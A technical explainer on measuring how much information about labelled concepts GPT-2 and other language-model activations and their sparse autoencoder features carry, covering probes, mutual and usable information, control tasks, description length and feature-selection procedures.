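# Measuring concept information in model activations with sparse autoencoder features, and assessing the compression ratio

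## Activations, sparse autoencoders and probes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one as a short list of active entries from a long dictionary. Researchers use SAEs mostly on language models, hoping that single entries will match things a person can name, such as text in Arabic or a mention of a president. The example throughout is GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. It is weak by current standards, but researchers have studied its internals closely.

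### Activations and concepts

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes every token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector of $d$ numbers for each token, called the activation and written $x$. In GPT-2 small, $d$ is 768. The activations here come from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. The activation is also called the dense representation because practically all of its numbers are nonzero on every token.

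A concept, written $C$, is a property that an input has or lacks. In practice, a set of labels defines it, with 1 for texts that have the property and 0 for texts that don't. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets labelled this way. One separates front-page headlines from other headlines, another basketball players from other athletes, and a third picks out tweets that express happiness. The labels come from outside the model, so the model may not represent the property in any simple way.

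### Linear probes and how to score them

A probe is a classifier that predicts the label from the activation. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the method its name and compared probes to thermometers, since they take a reading at some point in the network and leave the network itself unchanged. For a yes-or-no concept the usual linear probe is

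$$p(C = 1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

where $w$ is a vector of $d$ weights and $b$ a single offset. On GPT-2 small that makes 769 numbers to fit. The experimenter runs the model on the labelled texts, stores one activation per text (Kantamneni and colleagues take the last token, by which point the model has read everything before it), and adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimise cross-entropy, a loss that is large when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. The score then comes from held-out texts that played no part in the fitting.

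Accuracy is the share of held-out texts that the probe labels correctly when texts scoring above a chosen cut-off are labelled positive. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Suppose a probe gives three positive texts the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two negative texts 0.55 and 0.2. The positive text scores higher in five of the six positive–negative pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. The same probe's accuracy is 60% with a cut-off of 0.5 and 80% with a cut-off of 0.58. Accuracy can also make a useless probe look good when one class is rare. If 95% of texts lack the concept, a classifier that labels every text negative is 95% accurate but has an AUC of 0.5.

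A good probe score shows that a linear classifier can detect the concept in the activation, but not whether the model uses it. Alain and Bengio found that on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, probe error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers of an untrained network.

### Superposition

SAEs are needed because the 768 individual coordinates, or neurons, rarely stand for one nameable property each. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

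The leading explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A network in superposition represents more properties than it has dimensions. Each property $i$ has a direction $w_i$ in activation space, and the activation is a weighted sum of the directions of whatever is present:

$$x = \sum_i f_i\, w_i$$

with $f_i$ the strength of property $i$, zero when it is absent. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $d$. The price is interference. With directions of unit length, reading property $i$ by projecting the activation onto its direction gives

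$$w_i \cdot x = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j\, (w_i \cdot w_j)$$

and the second term is contamination from every other property present. With 24,576 directions in 768 dimensions, 32 to a dimension, a classical bound puts the largest overlap $|w_i \cdot w_j|$ at 0.036 or more. One overlap of that size does little harm, but thousands of properties active together would swamp the reading. Superposition therefore works only when few properties are present at once.

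*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the condition with three properties, each represented by a unit direction in a plane. The directions are 120 degrees apart, so each pair has an inner product of −1/2. If only one property is present, with strength $t$, the three projections are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$, and setting the negative values to zero (ReLU) recovers the correct strengths exactly. If all three are present with equal strength, the directions cancel and the activation is zero, so no decoder can distinguish this input from an empty one.

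The ReLU matters in another example from Shi and colleagues, where two independent on-off properties are stored as opposite ends of a single dimension. The best linear readout explains only half the variance of each property, however rare the properties are. A ReLU readout explains about 99% when each property is present 1% of the time.

Trained networks learn such arrangements. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five properties in two dimensions. When all five properties were usually present, the network stored only the two most important. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs that pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

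Elhage and colleagues stressed that their toy results did not settle what happens in real models. Mixed neurons are weak evidence of superposition, because rotating two perpendicular directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both properties even though the directions remain perpendicular. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) provide better evidence in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. They examined four families of open language models and found strong superposition, in which essentially everything has a direction and the directions overlap. Such models have to represent more than fifty thousand tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions, in addition to any more abstract concepts.

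### The autoencoder

Superposition suggests decomposing an activation using many more than $d$ directions, only a few of which are in use on any one token. Principal component analysis, the standard method for finding directions in data, returns at most $d$ directions, so it cannot do this. An ordinary autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input through a narrow middle layer, has the same limit. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that a sparse autoencoder allows the middle layer to be wider than the input but limits how many of its entries can be nonzero. This suits text because a corpus covers many concepts, but each sentence contains only a few of them.

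An SAE has two parts. In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) give in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the encoder and decoder are

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The encoder subtracts a fixed offset from the activation, takes the inner product of the result with each of $D$ learned vectors, adds a bias to each product and sets negative values to zero. This gives the sparse code $z$, a vector of $D$ numbers. The decoder multiplies each nonzero number by a learned direction, the corresponding column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds the products to give the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

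A feature is one entry of $z$ together with its direction. Many papers also use "feature" for the properties that the network itself stores, which can cause confusion because SAE features are only estimates of those properties. Shi and colleagues therefore call the entries latents.

Training needs no concept labels. It adjusts the weights over many millions of activations to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

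where the first term is the squared reconstruction error, the second is the sum of the feature values (none of them negative), and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Without the second term the SAE could reconstruct well with a code full of nonzero entries, which would be no easier to interpret than the original activation.

The SAE in the GPT-2 example comes from *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024). Bloom trained one SAE for each of twelve positions in the model, using the loss above and 300 million tokens of web text. Each SAE has 32 features per activation dimension, which makes 24,576 features, usually rounded to 25,000.

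### Four ways to make a code sparse

The original SAE recipe, which Bloom used, combines ReLU with an L1 penalty. The L1 term, the sum of the feature values, is a smooth substitute for the number of nonzero values, which changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. Suppose an activation consists of a single feature's unit-length direction with true strength $a$. For a feature value $z$, the SAE then minimises $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, and the minimum lies at $z = a - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $a$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. The penalty therefore removes weak features, as intended, but also makes the SAE underestimate the strength of every strong one, which is known as the shrinkage problem. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) notes that an SAE could also lower the penalty without changing anything else by making all its feature values tiny and its decoder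 directions correspondingly long. The usual remedy is to fix the length of each decoder direction at one.

TopK drops the penalty. The encoder computes all $D$ values, keeps a fixed number of the largest and sets the rest to zero. This let Gao and colleagues, who adopted TopK for language models, choose the number of active features directly instead of searching for the $\lambda$ that produces it. Without the penalty, the values it keeps also do not shrink.

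Giving every token the same number of active features is crude, since some tokens carry more information than others. BatchTopK, introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), applies the limit to a whole batch instead. With a budget of 32 features per token and a batch of 4,096 tokens, it keeps the 131,072 largest values in the batch, regardless of which tokens they belong to. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces the batch limit, so a token's code no longer depends on the other tokens in its batch. On GPT-2 small, the number of active features ranged from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others.

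JumpReLU gives each feature a learned threshold $\theta$, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. Rajamanoharan and colleagues designed it for features whose encoder value is high when the property is present and slightly positive when it is absent. Plain ReLU lets those small false positives through, and a lower bias would remove them but also understate the real ones. Their loss directly penalises the number of active features, using an approximate gradient for values close to the threshold. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) also uses JumpReLU in the SAEs it provides for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

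### Width, L0 and variance explained

Three numbers describe a trained SAE. The width $D$ is the number of features in the dictionary. L0 is the number of features active on one token, averaged over many tokens. The fraction of variance explained measures how good the reconstruction is. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a study of a network trained on the board game Othello, writes it as

$$1 - \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{d} \mathrm{Var}\big[(x - \hat{x})_j\big]}{\sum_{j=1}^{d} \mathrm{Var}\big[x_j\big]}$$

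with both sums over the $d$ coordinates of the activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. An SAE that returned the average activation every time would score 0.

Bloom reports an L0 (average number of active features) of 65.47 and 92.57% of variance explained at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Replacing the true activation with the reconstruction raises the model's next-token prediction loss from 3.3 to 3.45. These figures depend heavily on the layer. At layer 0, an autoencoder of the same width explains 99.15% of the variance with about 12 active features.

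The researcher chooses a dictionary's width, or number of features, before training, so a dictionary of a million features is not evidence that the model stores a million properties. Some features may also be dead, meaning they never activate. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% dead features when they took no steps to prevent them, though Bloom's layer 8 dictionary has none.

L0 (the number of active features) and variance explained are informative only together, because using more active features nearly always improves reconstruction. Even together, they can mislead. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active feature by giving each possible activation its own feature, but it would reveal no structure.

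L0 is also easy to confuse with $k$, the number of features given to a probe. A dense probe uses the whole activation, while a $k$-sparse probe uses only $k$ selected features. A probe might need just one feature to detect a concept such as "this text is in French", even on a token with 65 active features.

A sparse autoencoder's code for one GPT-2 token has 24,576 entries, 32 times as many as the 768 in the activation it represents. The code can still be a compression, as the literature regularly calls it, because nearly all the entries are zero and take few bits to transmit. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) puts the code at about 1,405 bits per token, against 5,376 for the dense activation, though the code loses some 7% of the variance. Other ways of counting give other ratios, and none of them shows whether the code preserves the concept a researcher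 cares about. Two questions therefore need separate answers: how much information a given set of features carries about a concept, and how small that set, or the code it comes from, is compared with the activation.

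## What it means for an activation to carry information about a concept

An activation carries information about a concept if knowing the activation makes the concept's label easier to predict. Information theory measures this improvement in bits. The size of the improvement depends on what the predictor is allowed to compute, so a sparse code can hold less information than the activation it came from and still give a better probe.

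### Entropy and mutual information

For a yes-no concept that a share $p$ of inputs have, the uncertainty before anyone looks at the activation is the binary entropy

$$H(C) = h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A balanced concept, with $p = 0.5$, has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. A concept present in 5% of texts has only 0.29 bits, because guessing "no" is nearly always right. The mutual information between concept and activation is the part of this uncertainty that the activation removes:

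$$I(C; x) = H(C) - H(C \mid x)$$

Here $H(C \mid x)$ is the average entropy left in the label once the activation is known. Suppose a yes-no concept is present in half of all cases, so its label has 1 bit of entropy. If half of the activations determine the label and the other half leave it at 50–50, the remaining entropy is half a bit, and so is the mutual information. An activation can never carry more than 1 bit about a yes-no concept, however many numbers it contains.

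Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that mutual information is what probing ought to estimate. Nobody can compute it directly, since the true distribution of labels given activations is unknown, but a probe gives a bound. The probe's expected cross-entropy on new texts, measured in bits, is never below $H(C \mid x)$, so

$$I(C; x) \ge H(C) - \text{cross-entropy}$$

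If a concept is balanced and the probe's cross-entropy is 0.2 bits, the activation therefore carries at least 0.8 bits of information about the concept. Most software reports cross-entropy in natural-log units, which are converted to bits by dividing by 0.693. The same bound works for labels with more than two values. In Pimentel and colleagues' data, English part-of-speech tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits. Their probe on Google's multilingual BERT language model left 0.23 bits unexplained, so the model's representations carried at least 3.38 bits of information about the tags.

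### Why a sparse code cannot add information

An SAE computes its code $z$ from the activation $x$ and nothing else. Two ways of splitting the information that $x$ and $z$ jointly carry about the concept then settle which of them holds more:

$$I(C; x, z) = I(C; x) + I(C; z \mid x) = I(C; x)$$

$$I(C; x, z) = I(C; z) + I(C; x \mid z) \ge I(C; z)$$

In the first line, $I(C; z \mid x)$ is zero because $z$ is computed from $x$ and adds no information once $x$ is known. Together the lines give $I(C; z) \le I(C; x)$, the data processing inequality. The difference between the two sides is exactly $I(C; x \mid z)$, the information about the concept that the activation adds once the code is known. The same argument applies to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, which the decoder computes from $z$, and to any selection of $k$ features. It requires the code to depend only on the activation, which is true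 of a BatchTopK SAE only after training.

The code holds less information about the concept than the activation does when the encoder gives the same code to activations that differ in how likely the concept is to be present. ReLU and TopK both merge some activations this way because they set small values to zero. A single feature merges many more. If it is zero on 99% of texts, it cannot distinguish those texts from one another.

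The full code can lose almost no information about the concept, even when the reconstruction is poor. The GPT-2 SAE at layer 8 has about 65 active features per token, each with a real-valued strength, and two different texts will almost never produce exactly the same values. The code then identifies the text, and so preserves everything the text implies about the concept, even though the SAE loses 7% of the variance. Pimentel and colleagues made a similar argument about BERT. If no two sentences share the same embeddings, BERT's embeddings contain exactly as much information about syntax as the raw sentence does. Mutual information therefore can't distinguish a representation that makes a concept easy to read from one that merely preserves the text. They concluded that research should focus on ease of extraction, but they did not define it.

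### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply such a definition. They restrict the predictor to a stated family $\mathcal{V}$ of functions and ask how much the activation helps the best member of that family:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(C \mid x) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[x](C)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(x \to C) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(C) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(C \mid x)$$

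$H_{\mathcal{V}}(C)$ is the lowest cross-entropy that predictors in the family $\mathcal{V}$ can reach without using $x$. The family must include predictors that ignore their input, so that usable information is never negative. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If it contains only linear probes, $H_{\mathcal{V}}(C \mid x)$ is the lowest cross-entropy a linear probe can reach.

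The result from an ordinary linear probe can be read as a lower bound on mutual information or as an estimate of linearly usable information. The choice matters when considering a stronger probe. Pimentel and colleagues wanted the tightest bound on mutual information, so they recommended the best-performing probe available, however complex. Usable information is defined relative to a family of probes, so switching to a stronger family changes the quantity being measured.

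Usable information does not obey the data processing inequality. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. A reader with unlimited computation could recover the plain text, so the encrypted and plain versions have the same mutual information with anything the message is about. For a reader with realistic resources, the encrypted version has almost no usable information, and decrypting it creates some.

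A linear probe on an SAE's code $z$ can sometimes predict a concept more accurately than a linear probe on the activation $x$. The probe on the code computes $w \cdot z + b$. Since $z$ is a ReLU of a linear function of $x$, this is a small neural network applied to $x$, with a hidden layer that the SAE's training has already fixed. A linear probe on $x$ chooses from a different set of functions. In general neither set contains the other, so either probe can be more accurate. The decoder is linear, so any linear function of the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is also a linear function of $z$, and with enough labels a linear probe on the reconstruction cannot beat one on the code.

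The smallest example is exclusive or (XOR), where the activation consists of two independent fair bits, $a$ and $b$, and the concept is "exactly one of them is on".

| $a$ | $b$ | Concept | $a$ without $b$ | $b$ without $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two bits determine the concept, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But each bit is on equally often whether the concept is present or absent, so the linear probe with the lowest cross-entropy has zero weights. It gives every input a probability of 0.5, has 50% accuracy, and extracts no usable information. No other weights rank the inputs better, since every linear score has an AUC of exactly 0.5, although a cut-off chosen for accuracy alone can get three of the four rows right. The last two columns of the table show an encoder with two features, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a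 - b)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(b - a)$, whose sum equals the concept. A linear probe on this code is always right, so linearly usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit while mutual information stays at 1 bit.

The same code loses most of the information about a different concept, "both bits are on". The original bits carry 0.81 bits of information about it, all available to a linear probe, but the code carries only 0.31 because it is identical for the rows 00 and 11. Training an SAE to reconstruct its input would also discourage this pair of features, because no decoder could tell those two rows apart. The XOR example shows that a code can make a concept easier to read, but whether trained SAEs often do so is an empirical question. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general case, in which a representation encodes a label in a highly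 nonlinear form and so has high mutual information but low usable information.

A shortage of labels can produce the same effect without any nonlinearity. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, a set of fixed word vectors. BERT's embedding determines the word, and the word determines its fastText vector, so the fastText vector cannot hold more information than BERT's embedding. On Turkish part-of-speech tags, however, the probe left 0.36 bits unexplained with BERT and only 0.23 with fastText, a reversal they attribute to the finite training set. Xu and colleagues prove that the error in estimating usable information typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, provided the family is not too complex. A sparse code cannot add information to the activation it is computed from, so when a probe on the code narrowly beats a probe on the activation, the code may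 have made the concept more nearly linear or learnable from fewer labels.

### From accuracy to bits

Many papers report only accuracy, which converts to a bound in bits. Take a balanced concept and a probe with error rate $e$. The predicted label $\hat{C}$ is a function of the activation, so the data processing inequality applies:

$$I(C; x) \ge I(C; \hat{C}) = 1 - H(C \mid \hat{C}) \ge 1 - h(e)$$

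The last step holds because, once the prediction is known, the only remaining uncertainty is whether it is wrong, which has entropy at most $h(e)$.

| Accuracy | Bound on information (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 0.90 | 0.53 |
| 0.9405 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 1.00 | 1 |

The bound is far from linear in accuracy. It falls by 0.06 bits when accuracy drops from 99% to 98%, about eleven times as much as when accuracy drops from 60% to 59%. This affects retention, the performance of a probe on the code relative to a dense probe. Suppose the dense probe scores 0.99 and the probe on the code keeps 95% of that, or 0.9405. The bound drops from 0.92 bits to 0.67, so only about 73% of it remains. Part of the gap between 95% and 73% arises because a probe with no information about the concept still scores 0.5. The probe on the code keeps 90% of the dense probe's advantage over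 that baseline. The rest of the gap arises because the bound is steep near perfect accuracy.

The 73% compares two lower bounds, so it is not the share of information that survived. A bound computed from accuracy can be well below the true value. In the earlier example, where half the activations determine the label and the rest leave it at 50–50, the best accuracy is 75%, which gives a bound of 0.19 bits, but the true figure is 0.5. Cross-entropy would give the right answer there if the probe's probabilities were accurate, but with an overconfident probe it can give a looser bound than accuracy does. A probe that is right 95% of the time but always assigns 99.9% probability to its prediction has a cross-entropy of 0.5 bits, which gives a bound of 0.5, whereas its accuracy gives a bound of 0.71.

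For an unbalanced concept, the bound becomes $H(C) - h(e)$. If a concept is present in 5% of texts, a classifier that always predicts the concept is absent has an error rate of 0.05, so its bound is $h(0.05) - h(0.05)$, or zero bits. The conversion applies only to accuracy, not to AUC.

### When the probe learns the concept itself

A probe trained on labels might succeed by learning the task from the labels, while the activation supplies little more than the word's identity. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how well a probe can do this. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as the real tags, and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. No grammatical regularity links the words to these tags, so a probe can only memorise them. A probe's selectivity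 is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. It was barely more accurate on the real tags but much better at memorising the random ones. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, the usual method for constraining probes, did not reliably help. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the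 first layer, which would help a probe on both tasks.

Pimentel and colleagues rejected the distinction between "the representation encodes it" and "the probe learned it", since the two are the same in information-theoretic terms. They also objected that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is a legitimate part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) suggests that control accuracy may not come from the probe alone, contrary to the assumption behind control tasks. It offers this as an explanation for why its prompting-based probe reached 74.48% on random tags, less than 20 points below its score on real ones, even though the paper's other tests pointed to that probe as the most selective method. The explanation is plausible, because a probe can look up a word's random tag only if the representation makes the word easy to identify.

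Low selectivity is therefore ambiguous. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as evidence that the representation encodes the property, but low selectivity as leaving open whether the probe used something spurious. The control is most informative when it targets a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often at earlier positions, so a probe could score well by using position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher than the shuffled-label control, by an average of 0.284 AUC on Llama 3.1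 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. A probe for a concept such as "this headline ran on the front page" would need a similar control for headline length or for particular words.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, answer the same objection by charging the probe for what it has to learn. Imagine a sender who has the activations and labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The description length is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit all the labels. If both already had a trained probe, the cost would be its cross-entropy summed over the examples. They don't, so the cost of the probe has to be counted too. (This is a different quantity from the description length of a whole activation, which measures the cost of sending $x$ itself.)

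Voita and Titov count it in two ways. The variational code sends the probe's weights explicitly, and weights that need little precision are cheap. The online code never sends weights. The sender transmits a first block of labels at full price, both sides train the same probe on them, and the sender uses that probe to compress the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With labels of $K$ kinds sent in $B$ blocks, the first of which holds $n_1$ labels, the length is

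$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{B} \; \sum_{j \in \text{block } b} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{b-1}(C_j \mid x_j)}$$

where $q_{b-1}$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before block $b$, and $q_{b-1}(C_j \mid x_j)$ is the probability it gives to the correct label of text $j$.

Suppose there are 1,000 texts with a balanced yes-no label, and the sender transmits the labels in blocks of 100, 300 and 600. The first block takes 100 bits whatever the representation. If a probe on one representation takes 0.2 bits per label in the second block and 0.1 in the third, the total is 100 + 60 + 60 = 220 bits. If a probe on another takes 0.8 and then 0.3, the total is 100 + 240 + 180 = 520 bits. The two probes might still be equally accurate after training on all 1,000 labels, in which case comparing their accuracy would not show this difference.

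Voita and Titov tested ELMo using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Hewitt and Liang had found that this probe has low selectivity. The online code lengths below are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

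At layer 0, which contains only word embeddings, the probe is more accurate on the random tags, but transmitting them takes nearly twice as many bits as transmitting the real tags. The variational code shows the same pattern and also prunes the probe as it trains. It keeps 33 to 75 units in the first hidden layer for real tags and 214 to 308 for random tags. Across ten probe designs at layer 0, accuracy is higher on the random tags in eight, but description length is shorter for the real tags in all ten.

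Description length also separates trained networks from untrained ones, though less sharply. Voita and Titov replaced the weights above ELMo's word embeddings with random matrices. On a larger tagging dataset, a probe reached 95.7% accuracy on the first random layer and 97.8% on the trained layer. The online code length was 294,000 bits for the random layer and 192,000 bits for the trained one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes the variational and online codes as the standard methods for neural networks.

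Compression cannot reduce the description length of the labels by more than the mutual information between activations and labels, so description length reflects both how much information is present and how hard it is to extract. This makes it a useful complement to accuracy for sparse codes, because one claimed benefit of an SAE is that finding a concept should take few labels.

### Information in single features

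A linear probe combines many features. To ask how much a single feature reveals, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compare how its values are distributed across $k$ classes of input. Let $f_i$ be the distribution of the feature's values on class $i$, and let $M$ be the average of the $k$ distributions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

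$$\mathrm{JSD} = H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)$$

It is zero when the feature's activations have the same distribution in every class, and $\log_2 k$ when the distributions do not overlap. Dividing by $\log_2 k$ and then taking the square root gives a value from 0 to 1. The separability score is the average of these values over all features, or over all neurons for the dense activation.

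When the classes are equally common, the divergence is a mutual information. In that case $M$ is the feature's overall distribution, so $H(M) = H(z_j)$, and the average of the $H(f_i)$ is $H(z_j \mid C)$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{JSD} = H(z_j) - H(z_j \mid C) = I(C; z_j)$$

For a balanced yes-no concept, the square of a feature's score is its information about the concept in bits. Because the score is a square root, it makes small amounts of information look larger. A feature with a score of 0.6 carries 36% of the label's entropy, and one with a score of 0.34 carries 12%.

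Fereidouni and colleagues scored Google's Gemma-2-2B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, both with publicly released JumpReLU SAEs. The five datasets cover part-of-speech tags (4 classes), news topics (AG News, 4), emotions (6), encyclopedia categories (DBpedia, 14) and named entities (7). The results for Gemma were:

| Representation | Parts of speech | AG News | Emotions | DBpedia | Entities |
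|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense activation | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| SAE, 16k features, L0 285 | 0.425 | 0.567 | 0.389 | 0.543 | 0.511 |
| SAE, 16k features, L0 116 | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| SAE, 65k features, L0 197 | 0.549 | 0.626 | 0.407 | 0.644 | 0.537 |
| SAE, 65k features, L0 93 | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |

Every SAE scored higher than the dense activation, and between SAEs of equal width, the sparser one scored higher on all five datasets. On the DeepSeek model, the SAE also scored higher than the dense activation on every dataset, for example 0.698 compared with 0.366 on AG News.

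Greater sparsity may help only up to a limit. An earlier version of the same paper (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) used two sets of film reviews labelled positive or negative. The score fell by 18% on SST-2 when L0 decreased from 116 to 55, and by 11.5% on IMDB when L0 decreased from 48 to 15. The 2026 version replaced these datasets with the two word-level ones, and its Gemma scores stop at an L0 of 93, so its results do not contradict the earlier finding.

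One rule in the score favours sparse codes by giving a 1 to any feature that fires for only one class, however rarely it fires. In a balanced dataset, a feature that fires on 1% of positive texts and no negative ones carries 0.005 bits and would score 0.07 without the rule. Dense neurons are nonzero on almost every text, so they almost never qualify. This rule could account for some of the gain from SAEs and from greater sparsity.

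An average over single features cannot measure how much information the whole code contains. In the XOR example, the two original bits together determine the concept, but each alone carries zero information about it. Each of the two sparse features carries 0.31 bits, and the separability score would rise from 0 to 0.56 with no change in total information. A higher score means that individual entries are more informative, which is useful to someone looking for nameable features. By the data processing inequality, however, the full code still cannot contain more information about the concept than the original activation does.

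Conversely, a concept may be present without having a dedicated feature. *AlignSAE* (2025) measures how much more information the most informative feature carries about a concept than the second most informative, as a share of the concept's entropy. On a task with six concepts, this difference was 0.000 for a standard SAE and 0.173 for one trained with concept labels. The paper attributes the zero to information spread over many features, though two equally good features would produce it too. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) combines features by treating a concept as present only when every feature in a chosen set is active. In very sparse SAEs, adding features to the set usually lowered F1, which penalises both false alarms and misses. This happened because features can cover different parts of a concept and rarely fire together. Probes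 on $k$ selected features avoid this problem by weighting the features instead of requiring all of them to be active.

### Decodable and used information

None of these measures shows whether the model uses the information about the concept. $I(C; x)$ and its usable counterpart would be the same even if no later layer used it. To find out, a researcher has to change the activation and observe the output.

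Fereidouni and colleagues erased concepts in the final layer of both models. For each feature value, their method estimates the probability that the value came from the target class, assuming all classes are equally common, and shrinks the value in proportion to that probability. They then compared the model's loss of accuracy on the target class with its average loss on the others. On AG News, erasing a class through Gemma's dense neurons lowered accuracy by 36 points on the target and 1 on the other classes. Erasing it through the SAE with 65k features and an L0 of 93 lowered accuracy by 62 points on the target and 2 on the others. Setting the most active features to zero was much less selective. On parts of speech with the same SAE, it lowered accuracy by 68 points on both the target and the other classes.

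Across both models and all datasets, separability correlated with the selectivity of this kind of partial erasure at $r = 0.77$ and with the selectivity of complete zeroing at $r = 0.66$. This is evidence that the features with separable values affect the output, at least in the last layer, where little computation remains between the activation and the prediction. However, the correlation pools dense activations with SAEs, which tend to score higher on both measures, so part of it may only reflect that difference.

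## Measuring how many features a concept needs

Researchers measure how many SAE features a concept needs by training probes on increasingly large sets of features and plotting the score against the size of the set. If a probe on a single feature scores nearly as well as one on the full SAE code, the SAE has concentrated the concept in that feature. If the score is still rising at a hundred features, the information is spread across many of them.

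### The procedure

The experimenter encodes the activations for the labelled texts with the SAE and reduces each text to one vector, either by keeping the last token's code or by averaging over tokens. The next step is to pick $k$ of the $D$ features. Trying every possible set is hopeless, since 24,576 features make about $7.5 \times 10^{19}$ different sets of five. Most researchers therefore score each feature separately and keep the $k$ highest. The usual score is the difference in class means,

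$$\Delta_j = \left|\, \bar z_j^{+} - \bar z_j^{-} \right|$$

where $\bar z_j^{+}$ is the average value of feature $j$ over texts that have the concept and $\bar z_j^{-}$ its average over texts that lack it. An alternative is the effect size known as Cohen's $d$, which divides the difference by the feature's typical spread within a class:

$$d_j = \frac{\bar z_j^{+} - \bar z_j^{-}}{\mathrm{sd}_j}$$

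Here $\mathrm{sd}_j$ is the standard deviation pooled over the two classes. Dividing by it matters because features differ in scale. In a GPT-2 experiment described below, feature 17,491 averages 10.285 in one class and 0.182 in the other, while feature 7,536 averages 0.757 and 0.011. The difference in means is more than 13 times larger for feature 17,491, but the effect sizes are almost equal, at 2.93 and 2.90.

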